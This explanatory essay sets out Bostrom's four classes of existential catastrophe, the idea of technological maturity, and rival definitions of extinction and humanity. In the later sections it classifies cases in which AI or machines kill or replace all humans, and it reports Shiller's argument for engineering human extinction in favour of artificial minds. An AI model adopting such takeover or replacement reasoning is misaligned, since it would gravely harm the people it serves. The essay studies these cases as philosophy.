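# Extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination: the four classes of existential catastrophe

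## What an existential catastrophe is, and the four classes in outline

An existential catastrophe is an outcome in which humanity dies out too early, or survives but permanently loses most of the valuable future that was open to it. A nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth would be one. Under the most cited account, a peaceful future without deadly disasters would also be one if technological development stopped permanently.

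That account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy*. Bostrom replaces his 2002 scheme with four classes of existential catastrophe: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. The war falls under extinction and the halted world under stagnation, and Bostrom regards the two classes as comparably serious.

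### The definition, and the difference between a risk and a catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Potential" here means the valuable future still open to that life.

Each adjective in the definition excludes something. Extinction has to be premature because, as Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever happens, if only through the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. The destruction of potential has to be permanent, which excludes even terrible setbacks if humanity recovers from them. It also has to be drastic, though Bostrom gives no figure. Greaves, who prefers to measure the loss in expected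 value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes), suggests that the threshold might be a 90 percent loss and adds that 50 percent would also be reasonable. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* requires the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential.

Bostrom defines only existential risk. Greaves reconstructs a definition of existential catastrophe from his, as the thing that an existential risk threatens. Writers do confuse the two. For example, Convergence Analysis cites a model of laboratory-made pandemics in which each pandemic has a one in 10,000 chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that 9,999 in every 10,000 pandemics carry no danger of extinction, which is presumably not what the modelers meant.

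A risk in Bostrom's sense also depends on what people know. In his example, a cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether it contains a hungry lion, even if it turns out to be empty. So a serious existential risk can exist without a catastrophe ever happening. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed, states that no existential catastrophe has ever occurred. It compares the existential catastrophes that humanity survives to a lifetime prison sentence or severe brain damage for an individual.

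Bostrom heads his list "classes of existential risk", but each entry describes an outcome, so the list works just as well for catastrophes.

### Scope and severity

To show where existential risks stand among other risks, Bostrom rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope, its severity and its probability. Scope is the number of people it would affect, and it can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) or pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity is how badly it would affect them. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable one does significant damage without wholly ruining people's quality of life. A crushing one kills, or reduces quality of life permanently and drastically. With probability set aside, scope and severity make a grid, which Bostrom fills with examples:

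| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One beetle species fewer | Aging | Existential risks |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one Picasso | Loss of cultural heritage | A dark age |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | A thinner ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | One more car in traffic | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |

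Only existential risks are in the top right corner of the grid, which is for harms that are crushing and affect every generation. A global tyranny and a dark age are also crushing, but they sit below the corner because they end. A tyranny that never ended would move up to the top row even if it treated each living person no worse. Aging is in the top row because it affects every generation, but it is outside the corner because people manage to live good lives in spite of it.

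Bostrom mentions two ways to extend the grid but doesn't pursue them. Its scope could include "cosmic" risks, which would also destroy the chance of intelligent life arising elsewhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth can affect, and its severity could include "hellish" fates worse than death.

"Crushing" is an odd word for a pleasant world that has merely stopped developing. It fits only if the reduction in quality of life is measured against the lives people could otherwise have had.

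### Why most of the loss lies in the future

Bostrom thinks we would misjudge the size of an existential catastrophe if we imagined something a bit worse than the worst disasters in history. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust hardly show on a graph of world population over the last century. An existential catastrophe would show as a drop, but most of the loss would be the future that never happens.

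Bostrom takes the point from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was far greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. The last 1 percent of deaths would therefore prevent nearly all of the history humanity could have.

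Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, they will live 10<sup>18</sup> years in total, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. The roughly eight billion people alive now are less than a millionth of that number of lives. The figures are far larger if humanity settles space, and one lower bound Bostrom gives is 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life.

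These sums rest on Bostrom's simplifying assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He does not try to settle the dispute among moral theories. On some other views, such as those that count only effects on particular people, it is much less clear that extinction would be enormously bad.

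Greaves shows how unusual this kind of loss is. When people speak of the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, they include the deaths it caused. But when they call early extinction or a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe, they are mainly thinking of harm across all the time that follows, which after extinction is time with no people in it.

Parfit's guess about what most people think has held up. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put his comparison to British adults, with 80 percent dead instead of 99. They counted only the answers of people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, from no catastrophe to total extinction. Only 23 percent of these people judged the step from 80 to 100 percent dead to be larger than the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. The share was 50 percent in a separate group that first read a short text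 on the long-term consequences, and 77 percent in a third group that read that survivors would go on to a very long future better than today in every way. An American sample showed the same pattern at somewhat lower levels (19, 39 and 67 percent). So people's answers depend a good deal on whether they have the future in view. That matters even more for stagnation and flawed realization, where there may be no death toll and the missing future can be the whole loss.

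### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, of which *Homo sapiens* is only the present form. By "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines humanity this broadly because he thinks the biological concept of a species is no guide to what is worth valuing. If people evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, that need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and it might be very desirable. He thinks permanently ruling out all such change could itself be an existential catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute adds that people merging with intelligent machines, or replacing themselves with them, need not be an existential catastrophe either, unless the new beings' quality of life turns out far inferior to ours.

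How we define humanity affects how we classify cases. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that comes from Earth, while Greaves would require that it also be sentient, meaning able to feel. Suppose that machines without any conscious experience replace all biological people and build a rich and powerful civilization. On Bostrom's definition humanity has survived, but nobody is there to enjoy the result, so he lists the case under flawed realization. On Greaves's definition the same future looks like extinction. Both would normally call it a catastrophe.

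### The four classes

The four classes are defined in relation to technological maturity, which means having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

Human extinction, as a class, means that humanity dies out before reaching that level. It has no subclasses.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It can take three forms. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present capability and never regains it. In recurrent collapse, humanity alternates between collapse and recovery without a breakthrough. In plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity, as in a peaceful world that has stopped advancing.

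In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value can now come about, and "irremediably" means that no one can feasibly fix this later. In one version, unconsummated realization, humanity has the mature technology but never puts it to good use, as with the unconscious machines. In the other, ephemeral realization, humanity uses the technology well at first, but the way it reached maturity means that the good state is bound to decay.

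Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and that later events permanently destroy them.

Four questions, taken in order, produce the same classes:

1. Does humanity die out before it reaches technological maturity? If yes, the case is *human extinction*. If no, go on.
2. Does humanity ever reach technological maturity? If no, the case is *permanent stagnation*. If yes, go on.
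3. Is the way in which humanity reaches it dismally and irremediably flawed? If yes, the case is *flawed realization*. If no, go on.
4. Do later events permanently ruin the good prospects? If yes, the case is *subsequent ruination*. If no, there has been no existential catastrophe.

Humanity can avoid all four classes of existential catastrophe and still die out eventually. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out long afterwards in the heat death of the universe.

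A stagnant humanity will also die out eventually without having reached maturity. Bostrom makes this point about recurrent collapse, where the cycles go on for a very long time and then end in extinction. Taken literally, then, question 1 would cover every case under question 2. The tree works if one asks what kept humanity from maturity. The case is extinction if humanity died out while it could still have reached maturity, and stagnation if it survived for ages but had permanently stopped progressing or kept failing to get there.

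Questions 3 and 4 can also be hard to distinguish, since ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination both begin well and end badly. They differ in whether the decline was already built into the way humanity reached maturity. If humanity enters maturity with divisions that are bound to split it into competing factions that no one can ever reunite, the case is ephemeral realization. If a sound and united civilization instead loses to a hostile power from another star, the case is subsequent ruination.

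Questions 1 and 2 are factual, while questions 3 and 4 require a judgment about what is valuable, so two people who agree on everything that will happen may still answer question 3 differently. Assigning an outcome to one of the classes also does not settle how bad it is. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe but allows that certain extinctions would be relatively benign under some theories of value.

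The classification matters because of a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls maxipok: when acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. For anyone who follows the rule, preventing a future that falls into one of the four classes is a dominant priority, but the rule gives no reason to prevent a future that falls outside them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes the rule.

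## Technological maturity, the line that separates the classes

Technological maturity separates the first two classes of existential catastrophe from the last two. Humanity loses almost nothing if it stops developing after reaching maturity, but if it stops short forever, it has stagnated, however pleasant life may be. Whether a halt counts as permanent stagnation therefore depends on where exactly the line lies.

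*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) originally drew the line at the attainment of "posthumanity". *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) explained a posthuman condition as a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition. That standard depends on how far people have moved from their present condition, whereas technological maturity, the standard in the 2013 paper, depends on how little is left to achieve.

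### The definition, term by term

A mature civilization has capabilities that give it a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

*Economic productivity* is how much a civilization can make from given resources. Bostrom points out that total output also depends on the stock of energy, land and other inputs. A newly mature civilization could therefore still be small, with nearly the best possible technology but only one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system.

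*Control over nature* includes control over human nature. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after a successful transition to superintelligence, describes human nature at technological maturity as entirely malleable. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, mentions two of its examples, nanobots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep and brain editing that gives people new knowledge without study.

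The *feasible maximum* is what humanity could achieve "in the fullness of time" if no catastrophe intervened. The definition sets no deadline, so slow progress does not count as failure. Physical limits, such as the speed of light and the amount of usable energy, still apply. Bostrom gives no figure for how close to the maximum is close enough.

In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom explains that a civilization has the *capabilities* required for maturity if it could easily and quickly develop and deploy the relevant technologies should it decide to. A civilization of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent these technologies would therefore be mature before it had built any of them.

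Technological maturity is a high standard. In Bostrom's examples, a mature civilization could presumably settle space on a large scale with von Neumann probes, which are automated spacecraft that build copies of themselves. It could also alter and enhance human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run whole-brain emulations (detailed software copies of human brains) and entirely artificial minds that are sentient and superintelligent. He expects it to have other capabilities that people today cannot fully imagine.

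In *Democratising Risk*, one of the main published criticisms of Bostrom's typology, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that it treats anything short of full exploitation of available matter as failure, and that it makes a failure to spread beyond Earth an existential risk. But maturity depends on the capabilities available to a civilization, so one that could settle the galaxy and chooses to stay at home is mature and has not stagnated. If staying at home wasted nearly all the value it could have realized, and the choice were irreversible, Bostrom's definitions would put it under flawed realization. The critics are therefore mistaken about the class, though they are probably right that Bostrom would call the outcome a catastrophe.

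### The Technological Completion Conjecture

In 2009 Bostrom offered a reason to expect that humanity, if it survives, will get close to the maximum technological capability. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide.

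Bostrom compares the possible capabilities to a large box of finite volume, and research to sand poured into it. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills. Likewise, funding one field instead of another changes the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected capability still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because general advances have made the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort.

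The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue. Someone can accept it and still expect permanent stagnation, for example because they think a stable world regime will block research.

Bostrom also describes two ways in which the conjecture itself could be false:

- Some capability might depend on a technology that physical laws allow but that is too difficult to develop, even with unlimited time.
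- Humanity might be able to develop some technology and never do so, even though research in general continues.

The first possibility has an odd consequence under the 2013 definition. A technology that no amount of effort could ever produce is hard to call feasible, so the feasible maximum must be lower than physics alone would suggest, and a humanity that had obtained everything else would be mature. Sheer difficulty therefore cannot easily cause permanent stagnation in the 2013 sense, because something has to stop people from developing technologies they could have developed.

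Cremer and Kemp read the conjecture as technological determinism and offer weather modification as a counterexample. During the Vietnam War the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research.

This is good evidence that states can hold a technology back for decades, but weak evidence against the conjecture, which has no deadline. For the same reason, no stretch of history could do much to confirm the conjecture either. Bostrom also rejects the strongest kind of determinism: he allows that the Industrial Revolution might never have happened, and that a civilization may obtain a capability and never use it. The critics have a stronger point when they complain that people in the field infer from such ideas that bans are pointless. That doesn't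 follow, because a ban that only delays a dangerous technology may still be well worth having.

### Why maturity matters for value

Bostrom gives two main reasons why losing the chance of maturity would be enormously bad. Mature technology would use matter, energy, space and time far more efficiently to create whatever is valuable, and it would bring far more of these resources within reach. Survival is a further reason. The brightening sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and humanity would die out if it could not leave.

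Three estimates of humanity's possible future give a sense of the scale:

| Estimate | What it counts | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> lives | Biological humans on Earth | A billion people at a time, for a billion years |
| 10<sup>34</sup> life-years | Biological humans in the accessible universe | One planet per 1,000 stars can support a billion people for a billion years |
| 10<sup>54</sup> life-years | Emulated human minds in the accessible universe | A star can power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second, a brain needs 10<sup>17</sup>, and stars last 5 billion years on average |

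The second estimate multiplies the first by the number of habitable planets. It assumes that each planet contributes 10<sup>18</sup> life-years, as Earth does, so the total requires about 10<sup>16</sup> such planets among some 10<sup>19</sup> stars. Bostrom gets the number of stars from cosmological estimates of how far anyone could ever travel in an expanding universe and how much ordinary matter lies within that distance. He concedes that the share of habitable planets is debatable, but changing it by a few orders of magnitude would still leave an astronomical total.

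The third estimate uses the same stars far more efficiently. Dividing 10<sup>42</sup> by 10<sup>17</sup> gives 10<sup>25</sup> minds running on the power of a single star. Over 5 billion years that comes to 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> life-years, which is more than the estimate for all biological humans around all the stars. In these sums, then, efficiency adds even more than reach does: spreading from Earth to the stars multiplies the total by 10<sup>16</sup>, and replacing biological people with emulations multiplies it by another 10<sup>20</sup>. (Bostrom also expresses the third estimate as 10<sup>71</sup> operations, which seems to leave out the number of seconds in a year. His assumptions imply more than 10<sup>78</sup>.)

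The 10<sup>54</sup> life-years from that last multiplication have value only if emulated minds have experiences. In 2009 Bostrom left open whether they would, and noted that the answer matters for the value of a future in which many minds are machines. If emulations have no experiences, a future full of them would be a flawed realization.

Bostrom argues that even on the smallest estimate, reducing existential risk is worth a great deal. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Cremer and Kemp reply that expected values are least reliable where probabilities are low and highly uncertain, and that the numbers can make personal intuitions look objective. Their objection counts more against the multiplication than against the estimates of lives at stake, and Bostrom grants that very small chances and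 infinite values raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

People could live most of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth without mature technology, so that estimate mainly shows how much would be lost through extinction. The argument against a stagnation that leaves people comfortable depends on the two larger estimates.

### Why a delay of millions of years counts as brief

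Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to judge a civilization by how well things go when it first reaches technological maturity, because it would start with so little. Nothing travels faster than light, so it would take billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually have. It could reach its maximum sooner if hostile aliens blocked its expansion. Almost everything it will ever produce therefore comes late, and a small permanent inefficiency loses far more value than a bad start.

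It might even be best to save most of the energy for later. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, so a civilization that waited for the universe to cool could compute more. By one calculation that Bostrom cites, saving all accessible mass-energy until the background radiation stops cooling would allow up to 10<sup>121</sup> irreversible computations.

On this scale he calls a delay of even several million years "brief". If the main harvest takes 5 billion years, for example, a pause of 5 million years is a thousandth of that. For anyone who accepts these sums, this weakens the case against cautious bans on dangerous technology, because a thousand-year ban sacrifices almost nothing as long as it does not become permanent.

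All this assumes that it doesn't matter who lives the future lives. Bostrom argues that even people who care only about effects on particular persons should consider the long run, because individuals in a mature civilization could live indefinitely, and how much life they could have would depend on the resources they controlled. But this argument applies only to people who live to see maturity. If maturity were delayed by 80 years, most of today's adults would die before it came. So whether a delay is trivial or disastrous can depend entirely on whose future counts.

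### One line or several

Bostrom's definition puts productivity and control over nature on a single level, though the two might not rise together. A world could have nearly perfect energy production and manufacturing without ever having learned to alter or emulate a brain. It would be near the maximum in one respect and far from it in another, and Bostrom gives no weights for combining the two.

The point about availability solves part of the problem. If that world could master the brain quickly once it decided to, it is already mature. A civilization with superintelligent machines could probably do so, which suggests that the ability to invent quickly matters more than any particular invention. The same point applies to a world that renounces some technology. If it could change its mind and have the technology soon afterwards, it is mature, and any complaint about it belongs under flawed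 realization. If it has lost the ability to ever get the technology, it has stagnated. "Quickly" is too vague to classify worlds that could get the technology in several centuries.

Social abilities raise a similar difficulty. In 2009 Bostrom used "technology" for all instrumentally useful information that people pass on through culture, including institutions and rules of parliamentary procedure. A mature civilization in that sense should also know nearly everything about how to cooperate. The forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses this wide sense and assumes that humanity would be safe if it discovered all possible technologies at once, because these include ideas about coordination and insight, so that only the path to maturity is dangerous.

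Bostrom's 2013 scheme needs a narrower sense of technological maturity because it treats technology, coordination and insight as separate dimensions. An ideal situation would have a high level of all three. One of his examples of flawed realization is a mature humanity whose divisions are bound to split it into competing factions. That could hardly happen if maturity included the ability to cooperate. The example could fit the wide sense if people can know how to cooperate without doing it, but then maturity in the wide sense would no longer guarantee safety.

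### Could a civilization know that it had arrived?

The definition of technological maturity requires that the important basic capabilities eventually run out. Some people doubt that there is a maximum, because every new idea can combine with older ones and the supply of ideas may never run out. But endless ideas are compatible with maturity if the later ones are proofs, songs or small refinements that add little to productivity or control. Bostrom's image of a finite box includes a limit on basic capabilities without an argument for it, although the physical limits on energy and speed make it plausible.

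Recognizing the maximum is harder. The best available method is probably what the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out how systems that nobody can yet build would perform. A civilization could compare its own capabilities with the results. But Bostrom warns that the method does not always give a definite answer, and it cannot cover possibilities that nobody has thought of.

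So a stagnant civilization might believe that it was mature, because its research would have stopped producing anything important, just as a mature civilization's would. In Bostrom's image, it can be hard to tell whether the box is full or you have been pouring into the same corner. Long and varied research makes this mistake less likely. Since a mature civilization need only be close to the maximum, it could be wrong about a few remaining technologies and still be right that it was mature.

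### The value judgment behind the line

Bostrom calls the criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation purely descriptive. Cremer and Kemp object that his definition nonetheless "enshrines a particular moral view", since it identifies desirable futures with technological maturity. This overstates the role of maturity in the scheme, which includes flawed realization as a class because a mature future can be dismal. But the scheme does count every future that permanently falls short of maturity as an existential catastrophe, which is a judgment about value.

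Greaves discusses how a writer can replace the evaluative part of a definition with descriptive language that picks out the cases the writer thinks matter most. The new definition is easier to apply, but it depends on the writer's beliefs about facts and values, so people with other beliefs may find that it picks out the wrong cases. Technological maturity seems to be a replacement of this kind. It works well for someone who thinks most of the possible value requires advanced technology, but badly for someone who thinks a good future mainly requires virtue, freedom or equality.

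Even a mature future that goes well might lack something that makes life meaningful. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life involves actually producing value in the world, which people in such a future could no longer do. Bostrom answers that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for the loss, and that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for meaning. Hammerton finds this at least plausible but objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh these goods against one another, which we would need to know to decide whether the exchange is worth it.

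## Human extinction before maturity

Human extinction covers every future in which humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. Bostrom thinks that sorting cases into this class requires no value judgment. The class may still be harder to recognize than it sounds, because it excludes some futures with no living human beings and could include one with billions.

### When extinction is premature

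Bostrom counts human extinction as premature if it happens before humanity reaches technological maturity, however long that takes. If people stayed on Earth with roughly their present technology for a billion years, until the sun made the planet uninhabitable, their extinction would still be premature, even though the species would have lasted about 5,000 times as long as it has so far.

If humanity reached maturity in 500 years and died out a century later, its extinction would fall outside this class because, as Bostrom notes, humanity would already have achieved its "capability potential". It would still be an existential catastrophe, since it would destroy nearly all the value open to a mature civilization, but it would count as subsequent ruination.

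Avoiding premature extinction isn't enough for what Bostrom calls an existential success. Humanity must also realize a reasonably large part of its potential before it ends, so a civilization that lasted as long as physically possible but wasted nearly everything would still have failed. An end at the physical limits of the universe can count as a success. Bostrom explained in 2002 that the region humanity could ever settle is finite, so even if everything goes well, its resources will eventually run out or decay. Since this may be "the best we can hope for", he thought it misleading to call it an existential risk.

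Other thresholds for "premature" are possible. Bostrom mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it hardly matters when humankind dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Someone with this view could also call an early extinction premature, but their threshold would presumably have little to do with technology.

### From the human species to Earth-originating life

Bostrom states his definition of extinction almost without argument. Greaves builds a very similar one in steps, by finding the faults in simpler versions:

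1. *The extinction of the human species.* This version includes the heat death of the universe, which nobody can prevent, so she adds "premature". It also attaches too much importance to the species. Humans might evolve into something else, or another kind of being might take over, such as enhanced humans, artificial intelligence or a competing species that had mutated. From an impartial point of view neither need be a catastrophe if the successors have what makes humans special. She identifies this as sentience, which gives humans a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, and intelligence, which gives them alone a realistic prospect of settling space.
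2. *The premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life on Earth.* If Earth became uninhabitable but people were living equally good lives on other planets, this version would wrongly count as a catastrophe the mere fact that Earth was empty. Location has no moral importance in itself.
3. *The premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life anywhere.* With the location gone, an unrelated alien civilization in a distant galaxy would be enough to stop the death of everyone from Earth from counting. Greaves wants to know how much value the event destroys, and the aliens don't reduce that loss.
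4. *The premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.* This is the best version she finds.

Greaves thinks even the last version is too narrow to define existential catastrophe as a whole, because it leaves out outcomes such as a permanent world dictatorship. It works better as a definition of the extinction class alone, although she doesn't say how early an extinction must be to count as premature. Bostrom's criterion, that extinction is premature if it happens before humanity reaches maturity, would fill that gap.

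One of Greaves's footnotes raises a problem for the word "sentient" in her definition of extinction. Suppose an AI without feelings takes over and humans die out, but the AI later creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. Greaves thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe. Yet for a period after the takeover, no life on Earth is both intelligent and sentient, so extinction seems to have happened on her definition. She could reply that extinction happens only if such life never returns. Bostrom doesn't need this reply, because he counts the AI itself as part of humanity.

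### Does humanity need human bodies?

The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from the dictionary meaning of the word, all living human beings taken together. In that sense humanity dies out when the last person does, as the dodo did. She tests this meaning on three cases in which people are still alive:

- *Last Man Standing.* A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population.
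- *The Stupid Virus.* A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can use complex language or produce art and science.
- *Hell on Earth.* Every human being lives a wretched life, for example after a climate catastrophe or under a totalitarian world government.

Finneron-Burns thinks that in all three cases humanity has ended although humans have not. She concludes that humanity means human bodies *with* reason, culture and flourishing. She rejects defining it by human abilities, achievements and flourishing alone, because machines could then carry it on without us. In her view, humanity would end if uploaded minds (copies of human minds running on computers) or artificial intelligence replaced all people, even if the machines could do everything people can.

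To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference who composes music and makes discoveries, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This is a good reason for people today to want human successors, but it is weaker support for her further conclusion that a flourishing machine civilization with no humans would be no better than human extinction.

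Bostrom can account for her three cases without making flourishing part of the definition of humanity. The couple in Last Man Standing will leave no lasting population, so that case is extinction with a short delay. Hell on Earth is stagnation or flawed realization, depending on whether the world is technologically mature. This seems better than her result, because her definition would imply that humanity had died out and come back if every life were wretched for a century and then improved.

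The Stupid Virus would cause human extinction, in Bostrom's sense, without killing anyone. He defines intelligence to include the capability to develop science and culture, so people who had permanently lost that capability would no longer be intelligent life. A milder loss would be stagnation, and he lists irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool as a possible cause of unrecovered collapse. He doesn't say how much ability people would have to lose for the result to count as extinction.

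Finneron-Burns cites Bostrom as agreeing that a small, miserable human population would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's example, though, is of people who have great technological capabilities and leave them unused. He classifies this as flawed realization and doesn't suggest that humanity would have ended.

### Descendants, newcomers and machines

In 2009 Bostrom distinguished two ways the human species could become extinct. It could turn into one or more new species or forms of life, or it could die out and leave no meaningful continuation. Only dying out belongs in the extinction class, because Bostrom still counts a new species descended from us as humanity.

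A species that arises independently is harder to classify. If a pandemic killed everyone and the descendants of some other animal built cities 50 million years later, they would literally be "Earth-originating intelligent life". But Bostrom describes such a species as filling the niche of "an extinct humanity". He thinks it far from certain that one would evolve, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes, and he sees no guarantee that it would have the qualities we value. So he evidently means a single line of descent, and the pandemic would still be a case of extinction, though perhaps a less bad one.

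For this reason, Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants", which excludes the city-builders but includes machines that people have made. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom it discusses, likewise extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

It also means that machines could kill every human being without causing human extinction in Bostrom's sense. This is a long way from ordinary usage. For ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, the question is "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?", and one of his candidates is a superhuman AI that transforms the Earth's environment because it is indifferent to whether people survive. But if the AI can develop science, technology and culture, Bostrom's definition includes it in humanity. Where the case belongs then depends on what happens afterwards:

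- The machines break down or destroy one another before they reach maturity. This is human extinction, and it happens when the last capable machine stops.
- The machines last for ages but never reach maturity, which is permanent stagnation.
- The machines reach maturity and make poor use of it, for example because they have no experiences. This is flawed realization.
- The machines reach maturity and fill the future with flourishing conscious beings. There has been no existential catastrophe.

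If whatever destroys humanity is too simple to develop anything, such as tiny robots that only copy themselves and consume the biosphere, the catastrophe counts as human extinction from the start.

The outcome with flourishing machines is hard to accept because it begins with some eight billion people being killed. On Bostrom's grid that is a crushing harm of global scope, but it doesn't ruin all later generations. His maxipok rule therefore gives no reason to prevent it, though he grants that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe, and not killing everyone is presumably one of them. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Bostrom's classification doesn't commit him to this, because an outcome can fall outside the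 four classes and still be one that nobody should bring about.

Bostrom has not always classified machine takeovers this way. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the sudden extinctions. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But he also listed a flawed superintelligence among the "shrieks", his name at the time for futures in which a posthuman world comes about but realizes only a tiny part of what is possible and desirable. In a note on a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, he wrote that this would be a shriek if the machine counted as a form of posthumanity. By the same reasoning, the giant calculator would also be a shriek, and in the 2013 scheme it is probably a flawed realization.

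The three definitions agree on fewer cases than one might expect:

| Case | Bostrom (2013) | Greaves's extinction definition | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into another intelligent species | Survival | Survival | Unclear |
| Everyone permanently loses the ability to reason | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Everyone dies, and an unrelated intelligent species evolves much later | Extinction, judging by his discussion | Unclear | Extinction |
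| Flourishing, conscious machines replace all humans | Survival | Survival | Extinction |
| Machines without experiences replace all humans | Survival, as a flawed realization | Extinction | Extinction |
| Every human life becomes wretched | Survival | Survival | Extinction |

### Where extinction ends and stagnation begins

In the literal sense, every permanent stagnation is also a human extinction, because a stagnant humanity eventually dies out. Bostrom's 2013 paper still classes recurrent collapse as stagnation. In 2009, he had instead classed a case as extinction if one of the collapses led to extinction, and reserved recurrent collapse for cycles that repeat indefinitely. But he also argued that such a cycle would almost certainly break eventually, so hardly any cases would count as recurrent collapse under that rule.

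One could separate extinction from permanent stagnation by how long humanity lasts. In 2009, Bostrom suggested a horizon of 100,000 years "for specificity" for his family of extinction scenarios. Natural hazards alone would be unlikely to kill a stagnant humanity within that time. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Even at that upper limit, humanity would have about an 11 percent chance of dying out from such causes within 100,000 years.

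But a time limit misclassifies some cases. Suppose humanity advances slowly for 150,000 years and dies in an asteroid impact a decade before reaching maturity. It never stagnated, yet a limit of 100,000 years would class this as stagnation. The opposite mistake occurs in an example that Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use for another purpose in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. After several thousand years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The same limit would class this as extinction, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord rightly say that the regime's takeover did most of the damage.

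A better test here is whether humanity died out first or lost any chance of maturity first. The asteroid case then counts as extinction, and the regime case counts as stagnation, provided that the regime's technology was not already mature.

This test can mislead when the chance of reaching maturity is small but not zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also consider a regime from which there is a slight chance of escape. Suppose humanity had an 80 percent chance of a good mature future before the regime and 1 percent after it, and the volcano then removes the last 1 percent. Strictly, the case is extinction, because humanity could still have reached maturity when it died. But the regime caused 79 of the 80 percentage points of loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the choice by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which allows the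 same history to contain two of them. If the whole history must go in one class, it is best classified by the larger loss, as stagnation.

Classifying a catastrophe by which failure came first is also misleading when people are already dying out. If a nuclear war leaves a few thousand survivors who can't rebuild, and their last descendants die 200 years later, the permanent collapse came first, but it would be perverse to call this stagnation. The length of survival does matter here. The most workable rule seems to be to classify by the failure that caused the greatest loss, and to treat a population too small or too damaged to last as already on its way to extinction.

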